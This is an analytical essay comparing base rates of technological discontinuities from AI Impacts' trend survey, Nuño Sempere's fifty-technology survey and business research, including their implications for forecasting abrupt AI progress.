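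## From counts to base rates per trend and per year

The survey gives four base rates for jumps that were both large and robust. AI Impacts found that 32 percent of its trends had at least one such jump, and that the average trend had about one every thousand years. These jumps made up about 1.4 percent of new records but 14 percent of all progress. The figures are compatible because they measure the jumps against different things, namely trends, years, new records and total progress. Using the wrong one can easily lead to an error of a factor of ten.

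### The share of trends with a jump

The table gives the counts behind the first of these rates.

| | All jumps | Large | Robust | Large and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |
| Average per trend | 2.3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.37 |
| Trends with two or more | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

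The columns overlap, so the 14 jumps in the last one also appear in the other three. Large jumps were more likely to be robust than moderate ones (14 of 39, compared with 6 of 49), presumably because a bigger jump is easier to tell from noise.

Ten events produced the 14 large, robust jumps, and those jumps fall in 12 trends:

| Area | Trends with a large, robust jump | Jumps | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
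| Structure heights | 3 | 3 | Pyramid of Djoser |
| Ship size | 2 | 2 | *Great Eastern* |
| Transatlantic messages | 1 | 2 | both telegraph cables |
| Transatlantic weapons | 1 | 2 | first non-stop flight, first ICBM |
| Transatlantic passengers | 1 | 1 | first non-stop flight |
| Bridge spans | 1 | 1 | George Washington Bridge |
| Altitude | 1 | 1 | Paris Gun |
| Explosives | 1 | 1 | nuclear weapons |
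| Superconductors | 1 | 1 | YBa2Cu3O7 |

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 percent) had at least one jump. The message and weapon trends each had two, making 14 jumps in total, an average of 0.37 per trend.

The 32 percent figure is based on only 38 trends. If those trends were independent and randomly chosen, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 19 to 47 percent. They are neither, so the real uncertainty is greater. The researchers also favored trends where they suspected jumps, which makes 32 percent something like an upper bound. The figure also depends on their method of extrapolation. If they had treated every trend as exponential, only nine trends (24 percent) would still have a large, robust jump.

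Merging overlapping trends avoids counting the same pyramid or ship more than once, but it is unfair to merge them only where they jumped. Merging the three height trends that one pyramid affected, and the two ship trends that the *Great Eastern* affected, leaves nine trends with a large, robust jump out of 35, or 26 percent. But this count does not merge the survey's other similar trends, which include three for particle accelerators, all smooth, and several for syphilis.

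Merging all the trends within each of the survey's 21 areas treats smooth trends the same way as trends with jumps. Nine areas have a large, robust jump, so the share rises to 43 percent. The count is nine whether or not the smooth trends are merged, so merging them accounts for the whole increase. An area also has more chances to show a jump than a single trend does, since a jump in any of its trends is enough. Explosives, for example, count as an area with a jump even though their cost showed no clear jump.

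The 21 areas still overlap, because three of them concern crossing the Atlantic. Counting those three as one leaves seven areas out of 19, or 37 percent. The survey's share is therefore between a quarter and a little over two fifths, depending on what counts as a separate case. No choice is obviously correct, but 32 percent is near the middle of that range.

### Two ways to calculate a rate per year

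The share of trends with a jump doesn't account for how long each trend's history is. The data cover 34 years of chess ratings and about 12,000 years of structure heights, and a jump has more chances to occur in a longer history. To estimate the chance of a jump in the next few decades, a forecaster needs a rate per year.

AI Impacts calculated a yearly base rate by dividing the number of large, robust jumps in each trend by the number of years covered, then averaging the results across trends. It left out trends where a comparison made little sense, such as those where the researchers had looked at only one development. The average was 0.001 jumps a year (0.1 percent) across the included trends and 0.002 (0.2 percent) among those with at least one such jump.

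The project page also gives a rate of around 0.02 percent a year, pooling the years of all the metrics. Pooling gives long records much more influence. For example, superconducting temperatures had one large, robust jump in the 82 years from 1911 to 1993, or 1.2 percent a year. The record for the tallest structure ever built also had one, but in about 12,000 years, or 0.008 percent a year. The average of those two rates is about 0.6 percent, while pooling the two trends gives two jumps in about 12,100 years, or 0.017 percent a year.

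AI Impacts warns that the pooled rate depends heavily on how often the researchers included thousands of years of poor data at the start of a trend. Nobody knows much about record heights between 10,000 BC and 4000 BC, but those six thousand years count three times in the total, once for each of three height trends.

Averaging has the opposite weakness, because a few short records can dominate it. Recalculating the rates from the start and end of each record gives an average of about 0.23 percent for the 12 trends with a large, robust jump, which agrees with the published 0.2. Superconductors account for more than 40 percent of that average. The two trends for the *Great Eastern*, if they run from 1637 to the ship in 1858, account for about another third. So three of the 12 trends account for most of the average.

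A trend's rate also depends on where its record stops. The explosives data end with the first nuclear weapons, so no later years without a jump bring the rate down. Extending the data to 2020 would lower the rate only slightly, because the record already covers more than eleven centuries. Extending the *Great Eastern* record to 2020 would cut its rate by more than 40 percent if no further jump occurred.

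### What the pooled rate covers

It is unclear which jumps the 0.02 percent refers to. AI Impacts calls it a rate of "discontinuities" without specifying whether they are large or robust, although the figures just above it on the page are for jumps that were both large and robust.

The arithmetic fits either reading. Without altitude, the trends cover roughly 55,000 years in total. The altitude record adds about 352,000 more because its first entry, a height of 25 metres, is dated to 350,000 BC. Dividing all 88 jumps by the combined total of about 407,000 years gives 0.02 percent a year. Starting the altitude record in 200 BC instead reduces the total to about 57,000 years, and dividing the 14 large, robust jumps by that also gives 0.02 percent. If the first reading is right, the pooled rate for large, robust jumps is only about 0.003 percent a year.

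In either case, the pooled rate is a poor guide to modern technology. All the large, robust jumps except the pyramid's three happened between 1858 and 1987. If the researchers had followed all 38 trends in every year from 1800 to 2020, they would have covered 8,360 trend-years, and the 11 jumps in that time would give a rate of 0.13 percent a year. They covered far fewer because many of the trends began later or ended earlier, so the pooled rate since 1800 must be higher than that, at least six times the published pooled figure.

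Grace notes that the concentration of jumps after 1800 could be partly due to better recent data, since she did not count a jump as robust when the data were too poor to be confident. Faster progress over the last two centuries could be another reason. But she saw no obvious rise in the rate of jumps since 1800, and seven of the nine events since 1900 that caused robust jumps happened by 1960.

### A worked example over thirty years

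Suppose someone wants the chance that a metric will have at least one large, robust jump in the next 30 years. If the annual rate r stays the same and each year is independent of the others, the chance is:

1 − (1 − r)³⁰

| Annual rate | How AI Impacts obtained it | Chance over 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | average across trends | 3.0% |
| 0.2% | average across trends with at least one jump | 5.8% |
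| 0.02% | all years pooled | 0.6% |

The highest and lowest answers differ by a factor of about ten, although all three come from the same survey. The first two are also imprecise because AI Impacts rounded the rates to one digit. An average of 0.1 percent could be anything from 0.05 to 0.15 percent, so the chance over 30 years could be anything from 1.5 to 4.4 percent.

If a forecaster knows nothing special about a metric, 3 percent is the most reasonable of the three. Nuño Sempere's figure in *a prior for technological discontinuities* is also about 0.1 percent a year, although he obtained it very differently.

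The 6 percent is too high as an estimate for a metric that has already had a large, robust jump, because it counts the jump that put each trend in the group. A trend with one jump in a century has a rate of 1 percent a year even if it never jumps again. A better guide is how often a second jump followed, and only two of the 12 trends had one. One of those second jumps came from the second telegraph cable, largely because the first had worked so badly.

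### Rates per record and per unit of progress

A rate per data point is sometimes more useful than a rate per year. For example, someone who hears that a new bridge has broken the record for the longest span may want to know how likely it is that the bridge is a large, robust jump. AI Impacts found that, on average, 1.4 percent of the new data points in a trend were large, robust jumps, or about one in 71. In trends with at least one such jump, the figure was 4.9 percent.

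The share of records that are large, robust jumps depends on how often new records appear. The bridge trend has about 20 records and one such jump, so its rate is 5 percent. The trend for passengers crossing the Atlantic also has one such jump, but it has about 70 records because shipping companies kept beating each other by small margins. If the researchers had missed half of those small improvements, this trend's rate would have doubled, even though the technology had progressed in the same way.

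Turning the rate per record into a forecast over time is risky for the same reason. A metric with a new record every ten years would have three in 30 years, and at 1.4 percent each, the chance of at least one large, robust jump would be about 4 percent. If the metric had a new record every year, the same calculation would give 34 percent. That figure is hardly believable, because frequent records usually mean small steps. Airspeed had 60 records before 1956, and none was even a moderate jump.

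The last of the four rates is the share of a trend's progress that came from large, robust jumps. It averaged 14 percent across all trends and 38 percent across those with at least one such jump. Grace describes the 14 percent as the chance that a given level of progress arrived in a large, robust jump. For bridge spans, the share is the chance that a length picked at random between the shortest and longest records was passed in such a jump rather than gradually.

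The longest bridge span rose from 105 feet in 27 BC to 6,532 feet in 1998, a gain of 6,427 feet. The George Washington Bridge accounted for 1,651 feet of that gain, or 26 percent, in 1931. A length chosen at random between 105 and 6,532 feet therefore has about a one in four chance of falling within the 1931 increase.

That calculation weights every foot equally, so an increase from 100 feet to 200 counts the same as one from 6,000 to 6,100. A logarithmic scale instead weights every doubling equally, and on that scale the bridge accounted for 15 percent of the progress. Across all the trends, the choice of scale makes little difference on average, since 16 percent of logarithmic progress came from large, robust jumps.

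For an individual trend, the share of progress that came from a discontinuity can depend on where the record ends. Explosives went from half the power of TNT to 4,500 times its power, and the jump to nuclear weapons accounted for nearly all of that gain, or 86 percent on a logarithmic scale. The share would be lower if the record continued to later, more powerful nuclear weapons.

Such jumps happen in only one year in a thousand but account for a seventh of progress, because most years contain very little progress while a jump carries a metric past many levels at once. The annual rate gives the chance of a jump in a certain period, whether or not the metric reaches any particular level. The share of progress gives the chance that, if the metric reaches a particular level, it gets there by a jump.

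Someone who already expects AI to reach human-level abilities, and wants to know whether it will do so abruptly, is asking a question closer to the second kind. The starting estimate is then about 14 percent instead of 3, before considering anything specific to AI. This is rough because it assumes that human level is no more likely than any other level to fall inside a jump. Like the 32 percent, it is also roughly an upper bound.

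### Differences between types of metric

All of these averages combine metrics that behaved very differently. AI Impacts sorted its trends by subject and by how much of a technology's purpose the metric captures. In the first sorting, *technical* metrics concern basic physical quantities, *product* metrics concern usable goods and services, and a few others concern whole industries or society. In the second, a *feature* is desirable but far from the whole point, such as the size of a ship. A *performance proxy* roughly measures what people are trying to achieve, such as the cotton that one worker can gin in a day. A *value proxy* also takes costs and everything else into account, such as the real price of books.

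| Type of metric | Trends | Jumps | Jumps per trend | Share with any jump | Share with a large jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product features | 16 | 73 | 4.6 | 81% | 69% |
| Technical features | 8 | 8 | 1.0 | 50% | 38% |
| Product performance proxies | 6 | 2 | 0.3 | 33% | 0% |
| All others | 8 | 5 | 0.6 | 13% | 13% |

Product features make up 16 of the 38 trends but have 73 of the 88 jumps. The other 22 trends average 0.7 jumps each. The contrast is smaller but still considerable in the share of trends that had at least one large jump, which was 11 of 16 for product features and 4 of 22 for the others.

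The overall average of 2.3 jumps per trend is therefore a poor description of the trends in the survey. It is half the figure for product features and more than three times the figure for everything else. Forecasters should expect more jumps than average in a feature such as ship size, and probably fewer in how well a product does its whole job.

The evidence for the second of those forecasts is weak, however. None of the six product performance proxies had a large jump, but with so few trends that could easily be luck. If 39 percent of such trends had large jumps, a sample of six would still include none about one time in twenty. There were only three value proxies, and none had a jump of any size. Grace adds that they were particularly hard to measure, so the researchers were more likely to miss any jumps.

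The difference may exist because a single feature is easier to push to an extreme than overall value. A builder can make a ship enormous by accepting that it will lose money, as the *Great Eastern* did, but cannot improve the ship's overall value that way. Grace lists a related question for future work, whether jumps are less likely when people put more effort directly into improving a metric, but nobody has tested this on these data.

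The jumps are concentrated even within the broad category of product features. Half of the 88 come from six trends, two for the size of the Royal Navy's ships and four for the height of structures. The navy's tonnage alone had 11. All 19 of the navy's jumps would disappear if a hyperbolic curve were fitted instead, so much of the average of 4.6 depends on one doubtful choice of curve.

The large, robust jumps are spread much more evenly across trends than the full set of jumps. If these 14 jumps had landed on the 38 trends at random, about 12 trends would have at least one and about two would have more than one, which matches what the survey found. If all 88 jumps had landed at random, fewer than four trends would have none, but 18 did. This comparison ignores the different lengths of the trends and the events that affected several at once. Even so, it suggests that the great majority of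 the clustering comes from smaller or less certain jumps, and that the type of metric may matter less for the jumps on the list of ten events.

Grace also found a strong difference between trends with a settled shape and those without. The researchers consistently treated 20 trends as linear or as exponential, and about half of those had a jump. They switched between the two shapes for another ten trends, all of which had a jump. A trend with no settled shape is harder to extrapolate, so it is more likely to miss its forecast by ten years. But the influence could also run the other way, because a jump can persuade a researcher that the trend has changed shape.

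### How the estimate changed

AI Impacts' view of how common jumps are has changed considerably since it began. In January 2015, Grace (2015) reported a couple of really big jumps, a couple of smaller ones, and many cases that were uncertain or not yet investigated. She dated the jump in superconductors to 1986 and put its size at about 150 years, whereas the finished survey lists two jumps in superconductors.

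AI Impacts' article on whether AI progress is likely to jump, first published in February 2018, refers to an "extremely low base rate for all technologies". The researchers had only about five verified jumps and several other likely cases as evidence. The article did not convert these into a percentage, which would have required a count of the trends the researchers had checked.

By early 2020 the project page listed 68 jumps in 17 trends, including 37 large jumps in 13 trends. By the time Grace reported the results in April, the total had risen to 88 jumps in 20 trends, including 39 large jumps. AI Impacts' March 2021 version of the page has the same figures.

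Most of the increase from 68 to 88 jumps in a few months probably came from adding ship size. *AI Impacts: Historic trends in technological progress*, a forum post that collected the case studies released around the time of the earlier count, does not include ship size. In the final survey, it accounts for 21 jumps in four trends, two of them large. Removing it leaves 67 jumps in 16 trends, including 37 large jumps. The remaining difference from the earlier count is one moderate jump in one trend, which the researchers may have dropped.

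The rise from five to 88 is also misleading because only 20 of the 88 jumps are robust. The group might not have noticed or counted jumps like the other 68 in 2018. The 20 robust jumps came from 15 events, so it is fairer to compare about five cases with 15. That is still a threefold increase, but the researchers had also investigated many more trends by the later count.

The published figures are slightly inconsistent. Grace's report counts 37 trends at the beginning and 38 at the end, and her groups by shape add up to 37. The percentages use 38, but using 37 would hardly change them. Twelve trends would still be 32 percent, and 20 would be 54 percent instead of 53. The project page lists six jumps for the navy's displacement trend, while Grace counts eight, and only eight gives a total of 88.

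AI Impacts updated its article on AI in May 2020, a month after Grace's report, but did not change the "extremely low" base rate or the count of around five. Someone who read only that article would get the older and more confident view.

Grace gave two reasons for thinking that jumps were more common than she had believed. First, she had taken the early difficulty of finding good cases as a sign that few existed. Better suggestions arrived later, and she now thinks the difficulty had more to do with how the group searched.

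Her other reason is that the later, more systematic method detects many jumps that do not look remarkable on a graph. She was less sure how much these matter, and her doubt is justified. A method that flags every ten-year departure from a best-guess line will find more jumps than a person looking for striking ones, even if technology is as smooth as that person believed. Her first reason is therefore a better one for revising an estimate of how often technology clearly departs from its past trend.

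## A survey of fifty technologies from a ready-made list

For his October 2020 survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere took fifty technologies from a Wikipedia list of articles on the history of technology. He wanted a base rate that did not depend on somebody noticing a jump first, and the list's editors were most likely not thinking about jumps. He read about each technology, mostly on Wikipedia, and decided that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the jumps big, or 24 percent of the fifty.

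Sempere (2020), in *Added techprior database*, published his verdict on every technology, with comments and some key dates.

| Size of jump | Number | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| Big | 12 | aviation, nuclear technology, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors, polymerase chain reaction |
| Medium | 9 | cryptography, glass, rail, water supply and sanitation, diesel cars, automation, television, steam engines, timekeeping |
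| Small | 11 | cycling, furniture, robotics, candles, sound recording, submarines, batteries, multitrack recording, paper, telescopes, wind power |
| Probably none | 18 | ceramics, film, photography, artificial life, calendars, chromatography, bladed weapons, condoms, hearing aids, telephones, internal combustion engines, manufactured fuel gases, perpetual motion machines, motorcycles, nanotechnology, oscilloscopes, portable gas stoves, roller coasters |

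The first three rows include the 13 doubtful cases. One of these, the transistor, is among the 12 big jumps.

### Judging by reading

Sempere's size ratings are impressions and don't correspond to fixed numbers of years. He rated the jump in glass as medium, although a bottle-making machine introduced in 1905 could make nine times as many bottles per worker as hand production, and the cost per bottle fell by a factor of at least 15. The machine could make 17,280 bottles in 24 hours with two men on each 12-hour shift, while six men and boys had made 2,880 by hand in a day. He rated the jump in rockets as big, partly because a new type of nozzle raised their efficiency from 2 percent to 64 percent, a 32-fold gain.

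He also used no fixed metric. The jump for aluminium was a fall in price, for cars a rise in production speed, and for diesel engines a rise in efficiency. He could therefore count a technology as a "yes" based on whichever quality had improved most, which makes jumps easier to find than if the metric were chosen in advance.

Judging by reading let Sempere include technologies with poor records. AI Impacts could not settle the case of aluminium because prices were missing for most of the years in which they collapsed, but Sempere counted it as a big jump. He thought AI Impacts' robustness requirement excluded many real jumps just because the data were thin or ambiguous, and he was surprised that the fall in book prices after the printing press did not meet it.

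Nobody can recalculate Sempere's verdicts, which depend on how much one person learned from an encyclopedia. He noted that chromatography and bladed weapons were "pretty unknown" to him, and he put both among the 18 technologies without a jump. Someone who knows little about a field could easily miss a jump. Sempere worried more that a person interested in jumps may see too many of them, and he suggested pooling the judgements of many people.

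Readers found mistakes. One pointed out that the Persian calendar has leap days, contrary to a remark in the survey. Sempere had explained the printing press as Europeans applying Chinese printing methods to a much simpler script. Another reader objected that Chinese and European printers almost certainly had no contact, and that Gutenberg's way of mass-producing type had no Chinese precedent. Sempere then marked his explanation as probably wrong. Neither correction changes a verdict, but they show how shallow some of the research was.

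The list is also not quite a random sample of technologies. Sempere acknowledged that its editors may have favoured familiar subjects and those from the English-speaking world. A technology probably also needs some success to get its own history article, although perpetual motion machines have one despite having had none. Some entries overlap, such as rockets and spaceflight, which both count as big. Even if the fifty were independent and randomly chosen, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 24 percent figure would run from about 14 to 37 percent.

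Sempere and AI Impacts also treat new inventions differently. Sempere marked five jumps as coming at the beginning of a technology, including three of the big ones: nuclear technology, spaceflight and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. AI Impacts leaves out first steps from zero, and it is unclear what earlier trend the polymerase chain reaction would have broken.

### From twelve big jumps to a yearly rate

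Sempere turned his count into a rate that he could compare with AI Impacts' figures. The calculation in *a prior for technological discontinuities* has three steps:

1. He assumed that a third of the 12 big jumps would prove large and robust under closer study. That leaves 4 of 50 technologies, or 8 percent, which he rounded to 10.
2. He measured how long each technology took to have its first big jump, and got an average of 88 years. One jump in 88 years is about 1 percent a year.
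3. He multiplied the two. A technology has a 10 percent chance of being the kind that jumps, and such a technology has a 1 percent chance of jumping each year, so the overall rate is 0.1 percent a year.

The fraction of one third used in the first step is an assumption, although it is close to the 32 percent of trends in which AI Impacts found a large, robust jump. If half of the 12 passed instead, the share would be 12 percent, and if a sixth passed, it would be 4 percent.

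The 88 years come from eleven waiting times: 13, 31, 32, 47, 65, 92, 100, 136, 138, 152 and 163 years. Sempere left out printing, whose jump he dated to 1450, because the next jump in his database came four centuries later. For the rest, he counted from the start of the technology or from 1750, whichever was later. Spaceflight, for example, began in 1865 in his database and jumped in 1957, after 92 years.

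Starting the count in 1750 greatly shortens the average wait. When Sempere counted from the first mention of each technology instead, and included printing, the average was 1,055 years, or about 0.1 percent a year. Petroleum, aviation, printing and aluminium account for nearly nine tenths of the total years because their recorded histories go back to antiquity. Sempere was right to distrust the longer average, but 1750 is also an arbitrary date, so petroleum's wait of 100 years means only that its jump came around 1850.

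A more serious problem is that all eleven waits come from technologies that did jump. The average is too short because it leaves out technologies that have not jumped yet but might after, say, 300 years. Recent technologies can only contribute shorter waits, since one that began in 1925 could have waited at most 95 years by the time of the survey.

The usual remedy is to count the years of every technology, including those that never had a big jump, and Sempere's database makes this possible. Each technology's years run from its earliest date, or from 1750 if that is later, until its first big jump, or until 2020 if it had none. The eleven that jumped contribute 969 years, and the 38 without a big jump contribute about 8,560. Eleven jumps in roughly 9,500 years is about 0.12 percent a year. If a third of these are large and robust, the rate for such jumps is about 0.04 percent a year, less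 than half of Sempere's figure.

The two calculations differ because Sempere's 0.1 percent is a rate for a new technology. If only some technologies are the kind that jumps, a long period without a jump is evidence that a technology isn't one of them, so its chance of jumping falls as it gets older. Applying 0.1 percent to every year of every technology would predict nine or ten large, robust jumps since 1750, but Sempere expected only four in the whole sample.

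This weakens the apparent agreement with AI Impacts, whose average was also 0.1 percent a year. AI Impacts measured its jumps but had gone looking for them, while this survey did not select technologies for their jumps but guessed how many would prove robust when measured. Over 30 years, a rate of 0.1 percent a year gives a 3 percent chance of a large, robust jump, while 0.04 percent gives a little over 1 percent. Both chances are low, so a forecaster would reach much the same conclusion from either.

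Sempere noted that an average wait may not translate into a constant yearly chance of a jump. There might be a minimum wait after an invention, or jumps might tend to come either within the inventor's generation or much later. It is hard to tell from only eleven waits.

### A comparison with AI Impacts' cases

An AI Impacts researcher replied that the two surveys' percentages describe successive stages of selection. AI Impacts' 32 percent is the share of promising cases that passed its tests for a large, robust jump. The researcher thought Sempere's 24 percent was roughly the share of all technologies that would initially look promising.

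On this view, a forecaster can multiply the two figures to get about 8 percent, the same as Sempere's 4 in 50. This gives his assumed third a better justification than he offered, provided that a technology he called big is about as promising as one AI Impacts chose to investigate.

The researcher could partly check this because the surveys had eight subjects in common. Sempere had rated seven of them as big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts had found jumps in three of the eight, all large and robust. Without the possible medium jump, that is three in seven, or about 43 percent, which is higher than a third. If the same share of all 12 big jumps were large and robust, about five of the fifty technologies, or 10 percent, would have had such a jump.

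Sempere did not read much into the difference. He calculated that if the true rate were 32 percent, a sample of eight would contain two large, robust jumps 28 percent of the time and three 27 percent of the time. He took three as a sign that his estimate was about right. But three in eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 14 to 69 percent, so the check could only have revealed a large error in his estimate. AI Impacts had also already considered the overlapping cases worth studying, so a smaller share of Sempere's other big jumps might prove large and robust.

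The researcher also pointed out that the fifty entries differ greatly in breadth. Robotics contains many technologies, while condoms are nearly a single one. A broad field may contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are very rare, so counting broad fields will overstate how often any particular technology jumps.

In reply Sempere sorted his list into 21 broad and 29 narrower categories.

| | Big | Medium | Small | None |
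|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 24% | 29% | 14% | 33% |
| Narrower categories | 24% | 10% | 28% | 38% |

Big jumps were equally common in both groups, though medium ones were more common in the broad group. Sempere suggested that two effects may offset each other. A broad field has more parts that can jump, but a jump in one part moves the whole field less, and a 1 percent improvement may be easier to make in candle-making than in aviation. The evidence either way is slight, since there are only five big jumps in the broad group and seven in the other, and Sempere decided which technologies were broad after he had rated the jumps.

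The researcher thought the broad-field rate of around 43 percent might apply to AI, but then doubted whether that rate was what mattered for safety. AI could have many jumps that are mostly harmless. A sudden improvement in diagnosing cancer would be much less worrying than one in predicting geopolitics.

The commenter who objected that a smooth graph can still surprise most people also argued that, with enough hindsight and enough variables, anyone can make an event look continuous. Sempere answered that he had not done this. He counted radar as a jump because progress was so fast, even though British and other engineers built several versions during the Second World War, each better than the last. He added that radar did affect outsiders' decisions, since German submarines became much less effective once the Allies deployed it.

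He also answered that if he had explained some jumps away, the true share of big jumps would be higher than 24 percent. That addresses the commenter's complaint, but 24 percent is still not a safe minimum, because he may also have counted jumps that never happened. Transistors are a likely example. Sempere credited the jump to the MOSFET, a type of transistor that made integrated circuits practical. Readers later pointed out that the MOSFET was at first slower and less reliable than its rival, and that the number of computations a dollar could buy grew at almost the same pace before and after its invention in 1959.

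### Ships and journeys around the world

Before he turned to the list, Sempere had measured jumps in ship length and the time needed to travel around the world in an earlier study, *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*. He warned there that he had noticed the ship *Great Eastern* because it was surprising, so it was of little use for estimating base rates. He suggested going through a Wikipedia list of engineering fields instead, much like the approach of the later survey.

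The study's figure of about 40 years for the *Great Eastern* and AI Impacts' figure of about 400 measure different things. Sempere counted the years from the ship's construction in 1858 to the first longer ship in 1899. AI Impacts estimated how long the earlier trend would have taken to produce such a ship. That estimate depends on the shape of the trend, so it falls to 11 or 13 years if the trend is a hyperbola. Sempere's figure doesn't depend on a trend, but it does depend on what happened after the ship was built. If shipowners lost interest in giant ships because the first one had lost money, the wait would be long even if a second one had been easy to build.

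Sempere's data support the simpler claim that the ship was far above the earlier trend. At 211 metres, it was nearly twice as long as the ships before it. He used a list of the largest passenger ships, which were routinely the largest ships of any kind until the First World War, and a comparison with large sailing vessels gave a similar result. Grace added a link to his graphs to her own report in May 2020. Both studies agree that the ship was a jump of more than ten years, but his doesn't help determine whether the jump exceeded a century.

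For journeys around the world, Sempere did use a backward measure, much like AI Impacts' own.

| Year | Change | Jump on a linear trend | Jump on a logarithmic trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1586 | later expeditions after the first two | 203 years | 240 years |
| 1870 | liners and trains | 740 years | 1,986 years |
| 1931 | aircraft | 11 years | 40.5 years |
| 1961 | Yuri Gagarin's spaceflight | 1 year | 27.5 years |

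Unlike in the bridge and superconductor trends, the logarithmic (exponential) figures here are larger than the linear ones, because the metric falls as technology improves. A straight line through two falling records soon reaches zero and then gives negative journey lengths, while an exponential curve flattens out and takes longer to reach any new low. The rule that an exponential trend gives smaller jumps therefore holds only for metrics that rise.

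The two jumps of more than a century are the least certain, because Sempere considered his data good only from 1870 to 1961. He was most confident about the jump in 1931, when aircraft replaced ships and trains, which is moderate on either trend. He also looked briefly at yacht races and at liners' crossing times from 1833 to 1952, and found no jumps in either.

### Applying the rates to AI

In *a prior for technological discontinuities*, Sempere adjusted his base rate to make a forecast about AI. He raised the chance that AI would ever have a large, robust jump from about 10 percent to 30 percent. He also raised the yearly chance of a jump, assuming AI is the kind of technology that jumps, from 1 percent to 2 percent. Multiplying the two new figures gives 0.6 percent a year, six times the base rate. These changes raise the chance of a jump within 30 years from about 2.6 percent to about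 14 percent.

He admitted he had not made the adjustment "in a principled way". He relied on his experience as a forecaster and thought more consideration might change the numbers substantially. He also noted that the figures might apply only while humans do the research. The only evidence he named was GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, which he thought might be a jump.

Commenters doubted that GPT-3 was a discontinuity. OpenAI had noticed that language models improved predictably as they grew, and GPT-3 continued that pattern on the usual measure, how well a model predicts text. Sempere replied that OpenAI had spent more money and built a much larger model sooner than he expected. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, while the largest earlier model, released four months before, had 17 billion. But after checking the published graphs, he agreed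 that they did not suggest a jump in how well it predicted text. Another commenter objected that other measures mattered too, because a model could still jump in reasoning or in writing code.

Commenters then discussed whether a sudden increase in spending could cause a jump. One estimated that an American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost about $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the largest projects in 2020. Even that 10,000-fold increase would have equalled slightly under four years of growth at the rate computing for AI was then growing, far short of AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. This is a strong argument against a ten-year jump in computing power, but it doesn't address jumps in what researchers can do with the same computers.

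Sempere's base rate also implies that a field becomes less likely to jump as it ages. AI was already more than 60 years old in 2020. If a field that old has not yet had a large, robust jump, his 8 percent base rate and average wait of 88 years imply about a 4 percent chance that it ever will. His 30 percent is therefore further from the historical record than it appears, and it depends almost entirely on his beliefs about AI in particular.

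He used the survey again in a 2021 discussion of gradualism, the view that AI will advance through many small improvements. Participants kept mentioning a 5 percent chance of a discontinuity, and Sempere objected that his base rate for big jumps was much higher. One participant accepted that 24 percent was reasonable for a big jump at some point in the history of a field, but gave four reasons for a much lower figure in this case:

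- The 5 percent was for a jump around the time AI first reaches roughly human-level intelligence, and a field's one big jump could come at any other time.
- Many people had worked on AI for around 60 years and had probably found the easy improvements already.
- Nobody could point to anything that should cause a jump, whereas people could probably have foreseen those in nuclear weapons and spaceflight.
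- The jump under discussion was far larger than Sempere's big ones, as if the first bomb able to destroy a city could also have destroyed the Earth.

The first reason is enough to reconcile the two numbers. AI Impacts found that in trends with at least one large, robust jump, such jumps made up an average of 38 percent of all progress. If human level is no more likely than any other level to fall inside a jump, Sempere's 8 percent becomes about 3 percent, and his 24 percent becomes about 9 percent. The participants' 5 percent is between these, so the survey does not show that it was too low.

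The participant also went through the 12 big jumps, but admitted knowing little about most of them. Aviation and the polymerase chain reaction looked like first steps from zero. The growth of petroleum was perhaps a better product replacing a worse one, and the rapid progress of radar was what a gradualist would expect from a huge increase in effort. Few people had tried to speed up car production before Ford, because cars had only just become commercially viable. Printing, rockets and aluminium seemed the closest parallels to a jump in AI. Those three are 6 percent of the fifty technologies, although a different reader might well have kept nuclear weapons and spaceflight, which the participant accepted as real jumps made possible by new physics.

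The participant thought the main disagreement was over the third reason, whether anything could cause a jump in AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued against gradualism in the discussion, and the participant took him to believe that general intelligence differs in kind from what neural networks were doing, as nuclear energy differs from chemical energy. If he is right, nuclear weapons are a better guide to AI than the average of fifty technologies, and Sempere's base rate is far too low.

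## Surveys of performance jumps in industrial and consumer products

Business researchers were studying sudden technical change long before AI Impacts began its survey, because such change can ruin an industry's leading firms. Tushman and Anderson (1986) called an advance a technological discontinuity if the older technology could not compete with it even after being enlarged, redesigned or made more efficient. Their definition compares a new technology with the older one, whereas AI Impacts compares a new record with the earlier trend.

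An advance can meet one definition without meeting the other. The George Washington Bridge was 132 years ahead of its trend, but it was a longer bridge of a familiar kind, and engineers had thought such a span feasible for decades. Liquid crystal displays (LCDs) are closer to the opposite case. According to Sood and colleagues, LCD monitors first surpassed the resolution of older cathode-ray tubes in 1996, fell behind again for a few years, and pulled decisively ahead in 2001. Sony had kept investing in tubes and later had to seek a joint venture with Samsung to make LCDs. Yet the average improvement in LCD resolution was only about 65 percent, or three years of progress at LCDs' usual pace.

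Tushman and Anderson distinguished breaks that build on existing firms' knowledge from breaks that make it nearly useless. They expected the first kind to strengthen existing firms and the second to bring in many new ones. AcaWiki reports that the evidence supported their basic hypotheses, although one of their three industries, airlines, had no breaks of the second kind.

Anderson and Tushman (1990), in *Technological Discontinuities and Dominant Designs*, described a cycle that begins with a technological discontinuity. Rival designs compete during an "era of ferment" until one becomes the standard, and firms then make small improvements to it until the next discontinuity. They studied cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. The design that introduced a discontinuity never became the standard, and the standard design always performed below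 the best available. Sales peaked only after a standard had emerged, so the best recorded performance can jump years before most buyers benefit.

They also predicted that most of a technology's improvement would come outside the period of small changes. Even if this is true, most progress need not come in single jumps, because an era of ferment can contain many successive designs. The two studies together cover only four industries and focus on what follows a break, so they are little help in estimating how often breaks occur across technology.

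### Steps and waits in 25 technologies

Research by the marketing scholars Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis is closer to a survey of trends. They describe improvement as sporadic, with long periods of no change followed by spurts of large gains. In lighting, for example, gas-discharge lamps stagnated and fell behind arc-discharge lamps, which improved every few years. After almost 20 years, a substantial improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again.

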